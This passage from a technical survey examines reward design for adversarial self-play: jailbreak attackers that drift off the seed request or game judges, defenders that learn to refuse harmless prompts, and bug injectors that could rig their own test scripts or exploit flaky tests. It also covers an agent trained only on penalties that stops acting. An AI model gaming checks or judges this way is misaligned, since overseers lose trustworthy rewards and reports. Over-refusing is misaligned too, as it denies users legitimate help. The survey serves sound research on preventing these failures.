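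The term can also be too small to stop the attacker from changing the seed's class. Suppose an attacker starts from a harmless seed. If it keeps the prompt harmless, its reward is 1 when the defender refuses and −1 when the defender answers. If it turns the prompt into a harmful request, its reward is 1 when the defender gives a harmful answer and −3 when the defender refuses. With a defender that refuses 5% of harmless prompts, the unfaithful rewrite has a higher average reward once the defender gives harmful answers to more than about 53% of harmful requests. A fixed defender may stay above that level throughout training, while a defender that learns will not. This could explain why faithfulness fell so far in the run with a fixed defender.

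The reward used by Wen and colleagues has no faithfulness term. In their formula as printed, whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the class of the seed, which the defender never sees. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question and the defender answers it, the defender loses the refusal reward because the query still counts as harmful. The attacker earns 0, which is better than the −2 for an honest attempt that fails. If their software instead classifies the rewritten prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, the harmless question would also earn −2.

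### Keeping the attacker on its task

Zhang and colleagues stop the drift with a gate. For a request $x$, an attack prompt $a$ and the defender's answer $y$, the attacker's reward is

$$R_A = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{sim}(a,x) > \tau\,]\cdot R_{\text{judge}}(x,y).$$

The first factor is 1 if the similarity between prompt and request exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The judge's score is 0 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one.

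Earlier systems compared the request with the defender's answer, which is closer to what the designer cares about but requires running the defender first. Comparing the request with the prompt lets a program reject a bad prompt before the defender sees it. In the published pseudocode, however, the defender answers every prompt before the similarity check, so the check would have to come earlier to avoid running the defender on bad prompts.

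The shortcut works only if similar prompts lead to similar answers. Let $\phi$ be the embedding function, with its outputs scaled to length 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that, for prompts close to the original intent, the average embedding of the answers is roughly $W\phi(a)+b$, for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$. The expected similarity between request and answer is then approximately

$$\langle W^\top\phi(x),\,\phi(a)\rangle + \langle\phi(x),\,b\rangle,$$

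while the gate computes $\langle\phi(x),\phi(a)\rangle$. Both are linear in the prompt's embedding, but they measure it along different directions, $W^\top\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x)$, which needn't agree. The paper's main text refers to a proof that the method is valid. Its appendix is more careful, calling prompt similarity a cheap candidate whose reliability has to be measured.

The threshold may accept a prompt that repeats the request and then asks about something else, and it may reject a faithful rewrite in very different words, even though the attacker is supposed to disguise the request. Raising the threshold stops more drift from the request but also pushes the attacker towards copying it.

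The main evidence for the gate is the run without it, in which reward rose and intent disappeared. The ablation experiments remove other parts of the system but leave the gate in place. A comparison of judges gives some indirect support. Across five target models, the attacker succeeded 92.8% of the time according to the judge used in training and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. The gap was much larger for ActorAttack, an existing method, at 75.4% and 40.9%. The trained attacker's results therefore don't seem to depend mainly on quirks of the training judge, though agreement that an answer is harmful doesn't prove that it answers the original request.

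Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 judge faithfulness directly. It rates each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the request ($f$), use of the assigned strategy ($c$) and coherence ($h$), and the prompt's score is

$$\mathcal P = \frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}.$$

A fluent prompt on the wrong topic, with ratings of 1, 10 and 10, scores 0.1. A plain average of the ratings would give it 0.7. The score for the defender's answer has the same structure:

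$$\mathcal A = \frac{\text{alignment with the request}\times(\text{harm}+\text{detail})}{200}.$$

A harmful answer to a different request should therefore receive almost no reward. This depends on GPT-4.1 detecting the change of topic, and the attacker is training against GPT-4.1. The ablations don't test this part of the design, since every version keeps the faithfulness ratings and the fixed rules.

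Faithful attacks can still be repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of framings for almost every request, and two methods for keeping outputs varied didn't solve the problem. A check that examines one prompt at a time cannot detect this repetition. The researchers suggest a separate reward for strategies that differ from those in earlier attempts.

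Paulus and colleagues hide the attacker's prompts from the judges that compare the defender's answers. These judges see only the seed and the two answers, so the attacker has fewer ways to influence them. On its own, this could encourage off-topic prompts. If the attacker won whenever the defender responded badly to the seed, an off-topic prompt would work as well as one that produced gibberish, because an off-topic answer is also a bad response to the seed. The design includes a separate faithfulness judge, and the attacker's reward is meant to penalise trivial or uninformative prompts. But a pairwise comparison always produces a winner, so training still favours one prompt when both are off-task, whereas a gate could void both.

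All four designs rely on learned models to recognise drift. Zhang and colleagues apply a fixed threshold to a learned similarity, and Liu and colleagues compare labels assigned by a learned classifier. Both checks can be deterministic if the models are frozen, but their criteria can't be read as rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues use judges to assess faithfulness, as do Paulus and colleagues. The search for code blocks, headings and lists is the only check on the attacker's prompt that is entirely rule-based.

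### A defender that refuses everything

The defender has its own trivial strategy of refusing every prompt, which earns the maximum reward if the reward is based only on safety. The equilibrium proof by Liu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because under its assumptions a plain refusal scores zero, which counts as safe. Wen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, which a defender that always refuses would also satisfy.

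Some trained defenders come close to this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an existing safety-training method, LLM-LAT, made a Llama model almost perfectly harmless but cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

The failure arose in Zhang and colleagues' system, where the defender is a small model that writes a short instruction to place before the user's prompt. When they trained the defender only on harmful requests, it began to attach warnings to harmless ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly solved a school mathematics problem about children following an ice cream truck, but refused the same problem when such a warning was placed before it.

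The usual remedy is to mix in harmless prompts and reward the defender for answering them. Liu et al. and Wen et al. use equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. The defender gains a fixed amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for doing the opposite. If all amounts are 1, a defender that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, for an average of 1. A defender that refuses only the harmful prompts earns 2 on both. Without the harmless prompts, both defenders would earn the same.

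GRPO training should include harmless prompts from the start. Once a defender refuses a harmless prompt in every sampled answer, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no learning signal.

Rewarding refusals correctly also gives the attacker a new way to win. Given a harmless seed, it can write a harmless prompt that contains nothing to answer. If the defender replies that it can't help, the classifier may count this as refusing a harmless request, and the attacker would then receive 1 instead of −1 under Liu and colleagues' reward. They don't report that this happened. A penalty for uninformative prompts would remove the incentive.

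Bullwinkel and colleagues also fill half of each defender batch with harmless requests. They score answers to these by multiplying relevance by detail, so a vague answer scores low. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is $1-\mathcal A$, which still favours flat refusals because a refusal gets about 1, while an answer that the judge rates as relevant, detailed and completely harmless gets only 0.5. Paulus and colleagues instead want the defender to deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject, and their judge picks the answer that does this better.

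For harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues reward correct answers:

$$R_D = \begin{cases} 0.8 + 0.2\left(1-\dfrac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The experiment uses 1,000 school mathematics problems that the Llama model had solved in all 16 attempts, so a wrong answer probably means the defender's instruction did harm. But on such easy problems, most groups contain only correct answers, which would all receive the same reward without the length term. GRPO turns even tiny differences in length into full-sized advantages, so the update from these groups favors only brevity.

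These problems look nothing like harmful requests, so a defender could learn to let mathematics through and refuse most other things. The researchers test for needless refusals on more school mathematics and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the defender wrongly flags at most about 0.5%. The defender therefore leaves ordinary questions alone, but these tests don't measure whether it can tell a program that reads public government files from one that deletes them, which is the sort of distinction Liu and colleagues' seeds require.

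In an ablation, Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful prompts, without an attacker. It answered 99.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts but only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written in the style of attacks. It apparently treated that style as a sign of harm. The defender trained with the full method answered 94.5% and 96.8%, respectively. However, 19.8% of attacks in the harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it, compared with 12.7% for the defender trained without an attacker. The ablation removes the whole game, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal reward.

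A stronger attacker can also make the defender more cautious. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against the defender less often (21.2%, down from 31.7%), but the defender also answered fewer of the harmless ones (88.8%, down from 95.6%).

These designs are hard to compare across papers because reported results for the same method vary. Liu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam answers 96.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, slightly more than before training. Wen and colleagues measured 90.4%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 82.8% from Paulus and colleagues, both lower than before training. The teams may have used different versions of the trained model or counted refusals differently. These gaps are as large as many of the differences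 the teams report between methods.

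## Checks that run the code

Running the code can settle many questions about validity in programming, whereas safety games need a learned model to decide whether an attack prompt still makes the original request. For example, an attacker that plants bugs, often called an injector, edits a working program, and the program's tests show whether the edit broke anything.

Take a function that charges 5 for shipping unless the order comes to at least 50:

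```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Three tests check that shipping is 5 for an order of 20 and free for orders of 50 and 80. If an injector rewrites the condition as `not total < 50`, the text changes but all three tests still pass, so the injector gets no credit for a bug. The test results depend only on what the function returns, unlike the text comparison that wrongly rejected "one half".

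The simplest check requires at least one test to go from passing to failing. Suppose an injector tries four edits:

| Candidate bug | Order of 20 | Order of 50 | Order of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment | pass | pass | pass |
| Delete the file | fail | fail | fail |
| Change the second test to expect 5 | pass | fail | pass |
| Change `>=` to `>` | pass | fail | pass |

The check correctly rejects the comment and accepts the changed sign, which makes the program overcharge an order of exactly 50. But it also accepts the deleted file, though no program is left to debug, and the changed test, though the program still works. The last two edits produce identical results. A usable check therefore also needs rules about which files may change and which version of the tests to use.

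### Seven checks for a planted bug

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a system with such rules. One model plays both the injector and the solver, which has to repair the bug. It works on real repositories, each containing a project's files and their history. Nobody tells the model how to run a project's tests, so the injector has to work that out. It then submits five files:

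- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a parser that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test
- a patch (a file of edits) that plants the bug
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests that would catch the bug

The solver receives the code with both patches applied. Its instructions are the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests the code should pass.

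The submission must pass seven checks before the solver starts. Wei and colleagues explain the purpose of only some, but it's fairly easy to see what an injector could do if any one were missing.

| | Check | Gaming it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list covers every file that the weakening patch touches | Inventing a test file that demands arbitrary behaviour, or keeping a weakened test in force so that the solver passes without a repair |
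| 2 | The parser converts the raw output into a result for each test | Submitting output that the software can't score |
| 3 | On the original code, the script yields more than a minimum number of passing tests | Blaming the bug for tests that never worked |
| 4 | The bug patch changes a minimum number of files | Planting a tiny edit in one file every time |
| 5 | A minimum number of tests that passed on the original code now fail | Adding a comment |
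| 6 | Some of the failing tests pass after the weakening patch | Weakening tests unrelated to the bug, which would give the solver useless instructions |
| 7 | Undoing the changes to any single file makes at least one failing test pass | Padding the patch with harmless edits to satisfy check 4 |

The last check, inverse mutation testing, is named after mutation testing, an older technique in which engineers break code on purpose to see whether the tests fail.

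The software also restores the listed test files to their original versions before it runs them. This undoes the changed test in the shipping example, so no test fails and check 5 rejects the submission. Restoring the files also prevents the solver from passing by editing the tests. The researchers delete the repository's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there.

Some of these checks are not strictly invariants, since some real bugs fail them. Check 4 can reject a serious bug in a single file. Check 7 rejects a bug in which two files independently break the same tests, because repairing either file alone leaves those tests failing. Check 7 also works only on whole files, so it misses a harmless edit next to a real bug in the same file. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine learning code, notes that an injection with edits in several places can mix harmless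 changes with real bugs.

The injector also writes the test script and the parser, which is a more serious weakness. It could write a script that searches the code for a particular comment and reports a failed test whenever it finds one. Adding the comment would satisfy check 5, and removing it would satisfy check 7. A similar trick for the weakening patch might let a comment pass all seven checks. Wei and colleagues don't report that their injector did this, but the checks seem to rely on it not doing so.

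### Rewards and results in Self-Play SWE-RL

Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug completely, usually out of eight. The injector's reward is

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails validation,}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The injector's reward is a variant of the "hard but solvable" reward in Hallucination Self-Play. The injector receives 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, and −0.125 for one that it repairs in five of eight. Bugs that are impossible or too easy are penalized slightly less than invalid ones, so that the injector can still learn from them. The solver receives 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

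Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The researchers estimate the noise in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so the 10.4-point gain is much larger than the noise.

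They also varied the injector's instructions. When they only asked for bugs, the injector made superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. The solver learned more when they asked the injector to remove large pieces of code, and most when they had it mix removals with reversals of old changes from the project's history. The checks don't distinguish between simple and complex bugs, because both can be valid.

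In another experiment, the researchers ignored the solver's success rate and gave the injector 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them. The results were almost as good. Their explanation is that a success rate from a few attempts is noisy and doesn't show the injector what made a bug hard. But no run left out the checks, so the experiments don't measure how much damage gaming would have done without them.

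Training both roles did matter. A model trained only to inject bugs became worse at repairing them. A model trained only on repair, using bugs saved from earlier self-play, also did worse than one that played both roles.

### A three-part test with existing tests

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, avoid the problem of an injector that writes its own test script. They start from 101 issues that developers have already resolved, each with a working repair and tests that confirm it. The injector plants a new bug in the repaired code, and the existing tests judge it. The published rule for a task $t$ and bug patch $b$ is

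$$Q(t,b) = E(t)\,V(t,b)\,T(t,b).$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. $E$ is 1 if the clean repository runs and its target tests pass. $V$ is 1 if the patch applies and obeys the edit limits, and $T$ is 1 if the target tests then go from passing to failing. The software checks them in that order, so a broken repository can't make a patch look like a successful bug.

The formula leaves out two conditions. A designated set of other tests must still pass, and the patch must not be catastrophic. These conditions help distinguish a subtle bug from a deleted file, since both make the target tests fail.

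In the shipping example, suppose the order of 50 is the target test and the other two tests must keep passing. The clean code runs, so $E=1$ for all four candidates. The comment gets $V=1$ but $T=0$. The changed test gets $V=0$ if the edit limits allow changes only to production code, as the description of the injector suggests. The deleted file breaks all three tests and counts as catastrophic. Only the changed sign passes every check.

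The reward for an invalid patch depends on why it is invalid. The injector loses 1 if the code no longer runs or the edit is catastrophic, 0.4 if the patch is invalid but the software can still evaluate it, and nothing if an otherwise valid edit breaks no target test. A valid bug earns 1 if it passes the researchers' selection rule for usefulness in training and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares this with Self-Play SWE-RL, with the minimum number of changed files set to one.

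| Candidate bug | Self-Play SWE-RL | SWE-Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Added comment | −1 | 0 |
| Deleted file | −1, unless a weakened test passes without the file | −1 |
| Changed test | −1 | −0.4 |
| Changed sign, repaired every time | −0.8 | 0 |
| Changed sign, repaired a quarter of the time | 0.55 | 1, if selected for training |

The two systems treat the deleted file differently because Wei and colleagues want the solver to practise rebuilding missing code. If the injector also rewrites a test so that the test no longer needs the function, the deletion can pass all seven checks. The solver would then have to reconstruct the function from the tests. Wei and colleagues instruct the injector to keep the project runnable, but the seven checks enforce this only indirectly.

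SWE-Growth's reward of zero for a harmless edit seems too high. A comment gets the same reward as a real bug that is too easy, and a higher one than a failed attempt at something ambitious. Suppose three of four attempts break the repository and the fourth adds a comment. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so GRPO gives the comment an advantage of +1.73, the same as "Paris" received in the capital of France example. This makes the injector more likely to write comments, even though the comment never reaches the solver.

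The solver often learns nothing from a bug, even a valid one. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues had a solver attempt each of 63 injected bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3. Because all four attempts at each of these bugs had the same outcome, GRPO got no learning signal from 79.4% of the set. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so at least those were solvable. SWE-Growth uses such a model as a teacher. The teacher supplies repairs for the solver to copy, and its success rate helps to select bugs for further training.

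After this training, a Qwen coding model resolved 31.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. The researchers' own version of Self-Play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with the 7.8 that Wei and colleagues report. Wei and colleagues used a different base model and far more computing power. The comparison between the two methods tests the teacher and the choice of bugs, so it doesn't show which set of validity checks is better.

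### Programs that must give the same output twice

*Absolute Zero* uses short programs instead of a repository and test suite. Its proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. The solver then has to work out the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind of task, it writes a program that fits several examples.

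Before accepting a program, Zhao and colleagues require it to pass three checks:

1. It runs without an error and returns something.
2. It doesn't use packages on a forbidden list, such as `sys` and `shutil`, which could harm the environment in which the code runs.
3. It returns the same output in two separate runs.

The third check prevents the proposer from using chance to make a task look difficult. If a program returns a random number from 1 to 6, the solver guesses the stored output about one time in six, so the task looks hard but solvable. Running the program twice exposes it five times in six, because the outputs differ. A program that randomly returns heads or tails passes the check half the time, but the proposer still loses on average, because an invalid proposal receives a reward of -1 and a coin flip that passes receives at most about 0.5.

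Running a program twice can't prove that it is deterministic. A program that returns a different value in 1% of runs passes this check about 98% of the time. Requiring determinism also excludes useful programs that use randomness, but Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the answer check simple.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average accuracy by 5.0 points on programming benchmarks and 15.2 points on mathematics, without using any human-written tasks. In an experiment with a related model, training both the proposer and the solver added only 1.4 points over training the solver and merely prompting the proposer. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that feedback about difficulty added little once the bugs were valid.

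### Behaviour that no test covers

A passing test suite shows only that the code works in the cases it covers. Suppose the injector changes the condition in the shipping function to `total >= 30`. An order of 40 now ships free when shipping should cost 5, but the tested orders of 20, 50 and 80 still give the right results. Both systems would reject this real bug because no test fails.

The same line can also earn a solver an undeserved reward. If the injector plants the changed sign and the solver "repairs" it with `total >= 30`, all three tests pass and the solver gets full reward for a wrong program, because its reward misses the same cases as the attacker's check.

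This risk is greater when the solver can see the tests. Wei and colleagues show it the original versions of the tests that were weakened. They acknowledge that a solver might learn to satisfy those tests without fixing the program, though they didn't observe this, and they suggest keeping some tests private. *Absolute Zero* does something similar when the solver has to write a program from examples. It shows the solver half the examples and tests the program on the hidden half as well as the visible one, which makes it harder to pass with a list of memorised answers.

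*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rejected bugs by choosing carefully where to inject them. Its software records which functions each existing test runs, and a coding agent plants a bug in one of those functions. The software then rebuilds the project and reruns the test. If the test doesn't expose the bug, the agent gets the output and tries again. The researchers built 1,300 cases from six Java projects this way for about $16,500. The drawback of this method is that it never plants bugs in code that no test runs.

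Some designers still add a language model judge to check what the tests can't. *BuggyMLE* validates its planted bugs with scripts, but a model compares each repair with the known bug to see whether the solver fixed the cause or only hid the symptom. This brings back the risk that a persuasive but wrong repair will be accepted, although the judge has the known bug as a reference.

### Tests that fail at random

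A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others without any change to the code. If a test fails 10% of the time, there is a 9% chance that it passes on the original code and then fails after someone adds a harmless comment, which makes the comment appear to have broken it. With 20 such tests, each failing independently, the chance of at least one false signal is about 85%, so a check that requires only one new failure would usually accept the comment.

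Inverse mutation testing doesn't help much here, because when it removes the comment and reruns the tests, the flaky test passes 90% of the time, as if the comment had caused the failure. The solver then receives a bug that doesn't exist. Wei and colleagues tell the injector to exclude flaky tests that fail on the original code, but a flaky test that happens to pass will stay. Running each version several times would catch more flaky tests but take more compute.

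An injector could also create randomness on purpose. In a theoretical appendix, Wei and colleagues describe an injector that can write its own tests and includes one that passes with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the solver does. Under their reward, with eight attempts, the injector would average

$$1-1.8\left[p+(1-p)^8\right],$$

which peaks at about 0.37 when $p$ is roughly a quarter. It could earn this indefinitely while the solver learned nothing.

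Requiring each test to be deterministic wouldn't stop this. A test could compute a number from the text of the solver's code and pass or fail the code based on that number. The same repair would always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail for reasons unrelated to whether they work. The test could also include an exception for the original code so that it always passes.

Check 1 blocks this version because the injector can't add new test files. The researchers describe another version that works with fixed tests. The injector puts the random failure in the program itself and makes the whole codebase too obscure for the solver to find it. They consider this hard to rule out in theory, but they didn't see it in training. They advise using many real repositories and stopping self-play before the injector has fully learned to exploit the reward.

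### Valid bugs that nobody would write

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found a problem that better tests wouldn't solve. They trained one model to plant and repair bugs in short Python functions. Each buggy program had to run and fail at least one test, and they rejected any program whose test output showed a syntax, import or name error. The rule against import errors would exclude the deleted shipping file, because the tests could no longer import the function.

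During self-play, the injector's bugs became harder and the solver became better at repairing them. But on bugs from other sources, the solver improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The injector had drifted towards edits that broke tests but didn't resemble ordinary programming mistakes.

To counter this, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They gave the injector a bonus when a code-embedding model rated its edit as similar to these, and they mixed the reference bugs into the solver's training. The table shows the share of bugs repaired on 127 test tasks, each with a bug from each of the four sources.

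| Source of the bug | Plain self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's code | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| OpenAI open-weight model | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Most of the improvement came on bugs from language models. On human-written bugs, the gain was about two tasks out of 127, which is weak evidence that the method solved the problem the researchers set out to fix. When they used only human-written bugs as references, the repair rate on such bugs rose to 67.5%, but the overall average fell to 34.4%. The reference set therefore affects which kinds of bug the solver learns to repair.

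Planted bugs can look natural. In blind comparisons by Qi and colleagues, two language models had difficulty distinguishing injected patches from historical ones. But their agent worked from a catalogue of ten common bug types and wasn't trained against a solver, so it wasn't rewarded for drifting toward unnatural bugs.

Wei and colleagues try to make bugs realistic in two other ways. They reverse old code changes, which can bring back mistakes that developers once made, and they reuse failed repairs as new bugs for the solver. A failed repair already breaks a test and reflects a mistake that the model actually makes, so the injector doesn't have to invent a bug.

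## Combining the checks with the judge's score

The attacker learns from a single number, so designers have to combine the check's pass or fail with the judge's score by deciding how a failed check changes the reward. Even with the same judge and the same check, this decision can affect whether the attacker learns to game the judge or to attack honestly.

As before, let $C$ be 1 if an output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $s$ be the judge's score. The main options are:

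| What happens when the check fails | Reward |
|---|---|
| The reward is zero | $C\,s$ |
| The reward is a fixed negative number | $C\,s-(1-C)\,m$ |
| The reward loses a weighted penalty | $s-\lambda\,(1-C)$ |
| A graded validity score $q$, from 0 to 1, scales the reward | $q\,s$ |
| The judge's score can't exceed a cap $c$ | $C\,s+(1-C)\min(s,c)$ |
| The software drops the output from the update | $s$ if $C=1$, otherwise none |

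When an output fails a check, the training setup can either replace the judge's score with a fixed negative reward or subtract a penalty from the score. If it subtracts a penalty, an invalid output with a high enough score can still receive a higher reward than a valid one.

Scoring invalid attacks at zero deters them only if valid attacks never score below zero. If the judge's scores run from −1 to 1, a valid attack that scores −0.4 does worse than an invalid one, so the attacker gains by breaking the rule whenever its valid attacks tend to score below zero. Multiplying the judge's score by a graded score has the same flaw, because it shrinks losses as well as gains. Kirchner and colleagues' reward of −2 for correct solutions avoids this problem. Shifting the judge's scores so that the lowest is zero would also work.

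### The earlier example with a check added

In the example of the imperfect judge, an honest attempt earned 0.22 on average and a gaming attempt 0.60. The table shows how these averages change with the reward given for a failed check. The last column assumes that the check wrongly rejects 10% of honest attempts, regardless of whether they succeed.

| Treatment of failures | Gaming, all caught | Gaming, half caught | Honest, 10% rejected |
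|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Reward of 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward of −1 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dropped | none | 0.60 for those kept | 0.22 for those kept |

If the check catches every gaming output, a subtracted penalty deters gaming only when it exceeds 0.38, the difference between the two averages. If the check catches half of them, the penalty has to exceed 0.76. If it also rejects 10% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 0.95.

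Giving rejected outputs a reward of zero isn't enough when the check catches only half of gaming outputs, because gaming still gets an average reward of 0.30. A zero reward works only if the check catches at least 63% of gaming outputs. A reward of −1 lowers that minimum to 24%, or to about 31% if the check also rejects 10% of honest attempts.

But the negative reward makes false rejections harmful. Once the check rejects more than about 18% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns less than zero on average. The attacker then does better with a wrong answer that always passes the check and never fools anyone. If a stronger defender has already cut the average reward for honest attempts to 0.09, a false rejection rate of about 8% is enough to cause this.

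These averages also assume that the attacker can't learn which gaming outputs the check will catch. That assumption can easily fail when the check is deterministic. If a text search always catches "Paris" and always misses "the City of Light", the attacker can switch to the second answer, which still earns 0.60. A reward of −1 for "Paris" helps against the other phrase only if the update makes true answers in general less likely.

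The cap of 0.2 comes from the vocabulary check in the AgentTune toolkit. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the toolkit, presents the cap as protection against judges that reward hallucinations. In the example, a capped gaming output earns 0.12. If the check catches every case, gaming earns less than honest attempts while they average 0.22, but more once a stronger defender pushes that average down to 0.09. A cap suits a check that gives only a warning sign, since a well-grounded answer might share no words with its source. There is little reason to give any reward to an attack that is certainly invalid.

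### A group of eight attempts

GRPO compares each output only with the others in its group, so average rewards don't determine what the attacker learns. Suppose an attacker samples eight outputs for one task, of which four are invalid and four are valid but fail to fool the defender.

If invalid outputs earn zero, all eight rewards are zero and the group produces no update. If invalid outputs earn −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the invalid outputs get an advantage of −1 and the valid ones +1. The attacker learns to make valid attempts before it has ever made a successful one. If the software drops the invalid outputs, four equal rewards remain and there is again no update.

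In this group, the size of the negative reward doesn't affect the advantages. A reward of −0.1 also gives advantages of −1 and +1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size matters once an attempt succeeds. In the next table, a success that earns 1 replaces one of the four valid failures.

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Advantage of the 4 invalid | Advantage of the 3 valid failures | Advantage of the success |
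|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Reward of −0.1 | −0.50 | −0.21 | +2.62 |
| Reward of −1 | −0.90 | +0.54 | +1.98 |
| Reward of −5 | −0.99 | +0.90 | +1.28 |
| Dropped | none | −0.58 | +1.73 |

If invalid outputs receive a reward of −5, the update favours a valid failure almost as much as a success, so the attacker learns to follow the rules but gets little help in learning to attack. If they receive zero, the update treats valid failures and invalid outputs alike. A moderate negative reward teaches the attacker both to follow the rules and to attack.

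Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, derive the general condition. They train agents that act through tools, and they add a score for how the agent behaved, $\Phi$, to a reward for the outcome, $O$. With $R=O+\beta\Phi$, the variance of the rewards within a group is

$$\text{Var}(R)=\text{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, $O$ is the same for each and only the middle term remains. All the differences that GRPO learns from must then come from the added score. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard groups with equal outcomes. Li and Shi prefer a penalty, since early in training some attempts usually break a rule while others don't, and a program can detect this with little compute.

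But a penalty can't help if all eight outputs are invalid. Eight rewards of −1 produce no update, just like eight zeros.

### Penalties with nothing to pursue

The group in which only validity separates the outputs is also the most dangerous. The attacker may learn to produce valid outputs first, but it may never learn anything else. In the capital of France game, "banana" is a valid wrong answer that never fools the defender. If all four valid attempts say "banana", the penalty on the invalid attempts makes "banana" more likely.

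Li and Shi call the extreme form of this the inaction trap. They tested agents on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. When they trained with penalties for violations and no reward for completing the task, task success fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They recommend penalizing only specific forbidden actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by not acting.

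Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks done with shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model committed 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it, averaged over five runs. The model hadn't become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty and 4 without it. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the noise. Because success was so low, these results are weak evidence about whether the penalty would hinder a more capable agent.

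On the simulated tasks, adding the penalty to the outcome reward did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and complied. Li and Shi also had to reward the compliant action, start from a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour, and phase out the shaping once the agent complied.

Their rules differ from validity checks because the outcome reward can still be meaningful when an agent breaks one. An agent that phones a customer outside business hours may still resolve the customer's problem, so it makes sense to subtract a penalty from the reward. An attacker that answers "Paris" hasn't attacked at all, so the judge's score for that answer doesn't measure anything the designer wants. This favours replacing the score over subtracting from it.

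### Gates compared with finite penalties

Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to prove in *TEMPO* that a gate is better than any finite penalty. Their models predict past events, such as stock returns and court decisions, and may use only information from before a cutoff date. Each prediction comes with a list of dated evidence. A language model corrects implausible dates, and the software then counts the claims dated after the cutoff, which the researchers call leaks.

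Their gate applies to a whole GRPO group. If even one output in the group leaks, the software ignores accuracy for all of them and bases each reward on the output's own number of leaks, $n$:

$$r=e^{-0.5\,n}.$$

A clean output gets 1, an output with one leak gets 0.61, and an output with two leaks gets 0.37. Clean outputs with good evidence also get small bonuses. Accuracy counts only when every output in the group is clean.

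Zhang and Stadie point out that if a designer instead subtracts $\mu$ for each leak, the model gains from $\Delta c$ additional leaks whenever they raise its accuracy reward by more than $\mu\,\Delta c$. Under the gate, if each output leaks with probability $q$, a group of $G$ outputs is clean with probability $(1-q)^G$, and better accuracy increases the reward only in clean groups. As $G$ grows, this probability approaches zero for any positive $q$. They conclude that no finite gain in accuracy can make leaking worthwhile.

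The proof depends on $G$ being large. With groups of eight and leaks in 1% of outputs, 92% of groups contain no leaks, so accuracy is rewarded nearly as much as it would be if there were none. The case against penalties also assumes that accuracy gains can exceed any penalty, but accuracy rewards in TEMPO lie between 0 and 1. A penalty of more than 1 per leak would outweigh any gain in accuracy reward from leaking.

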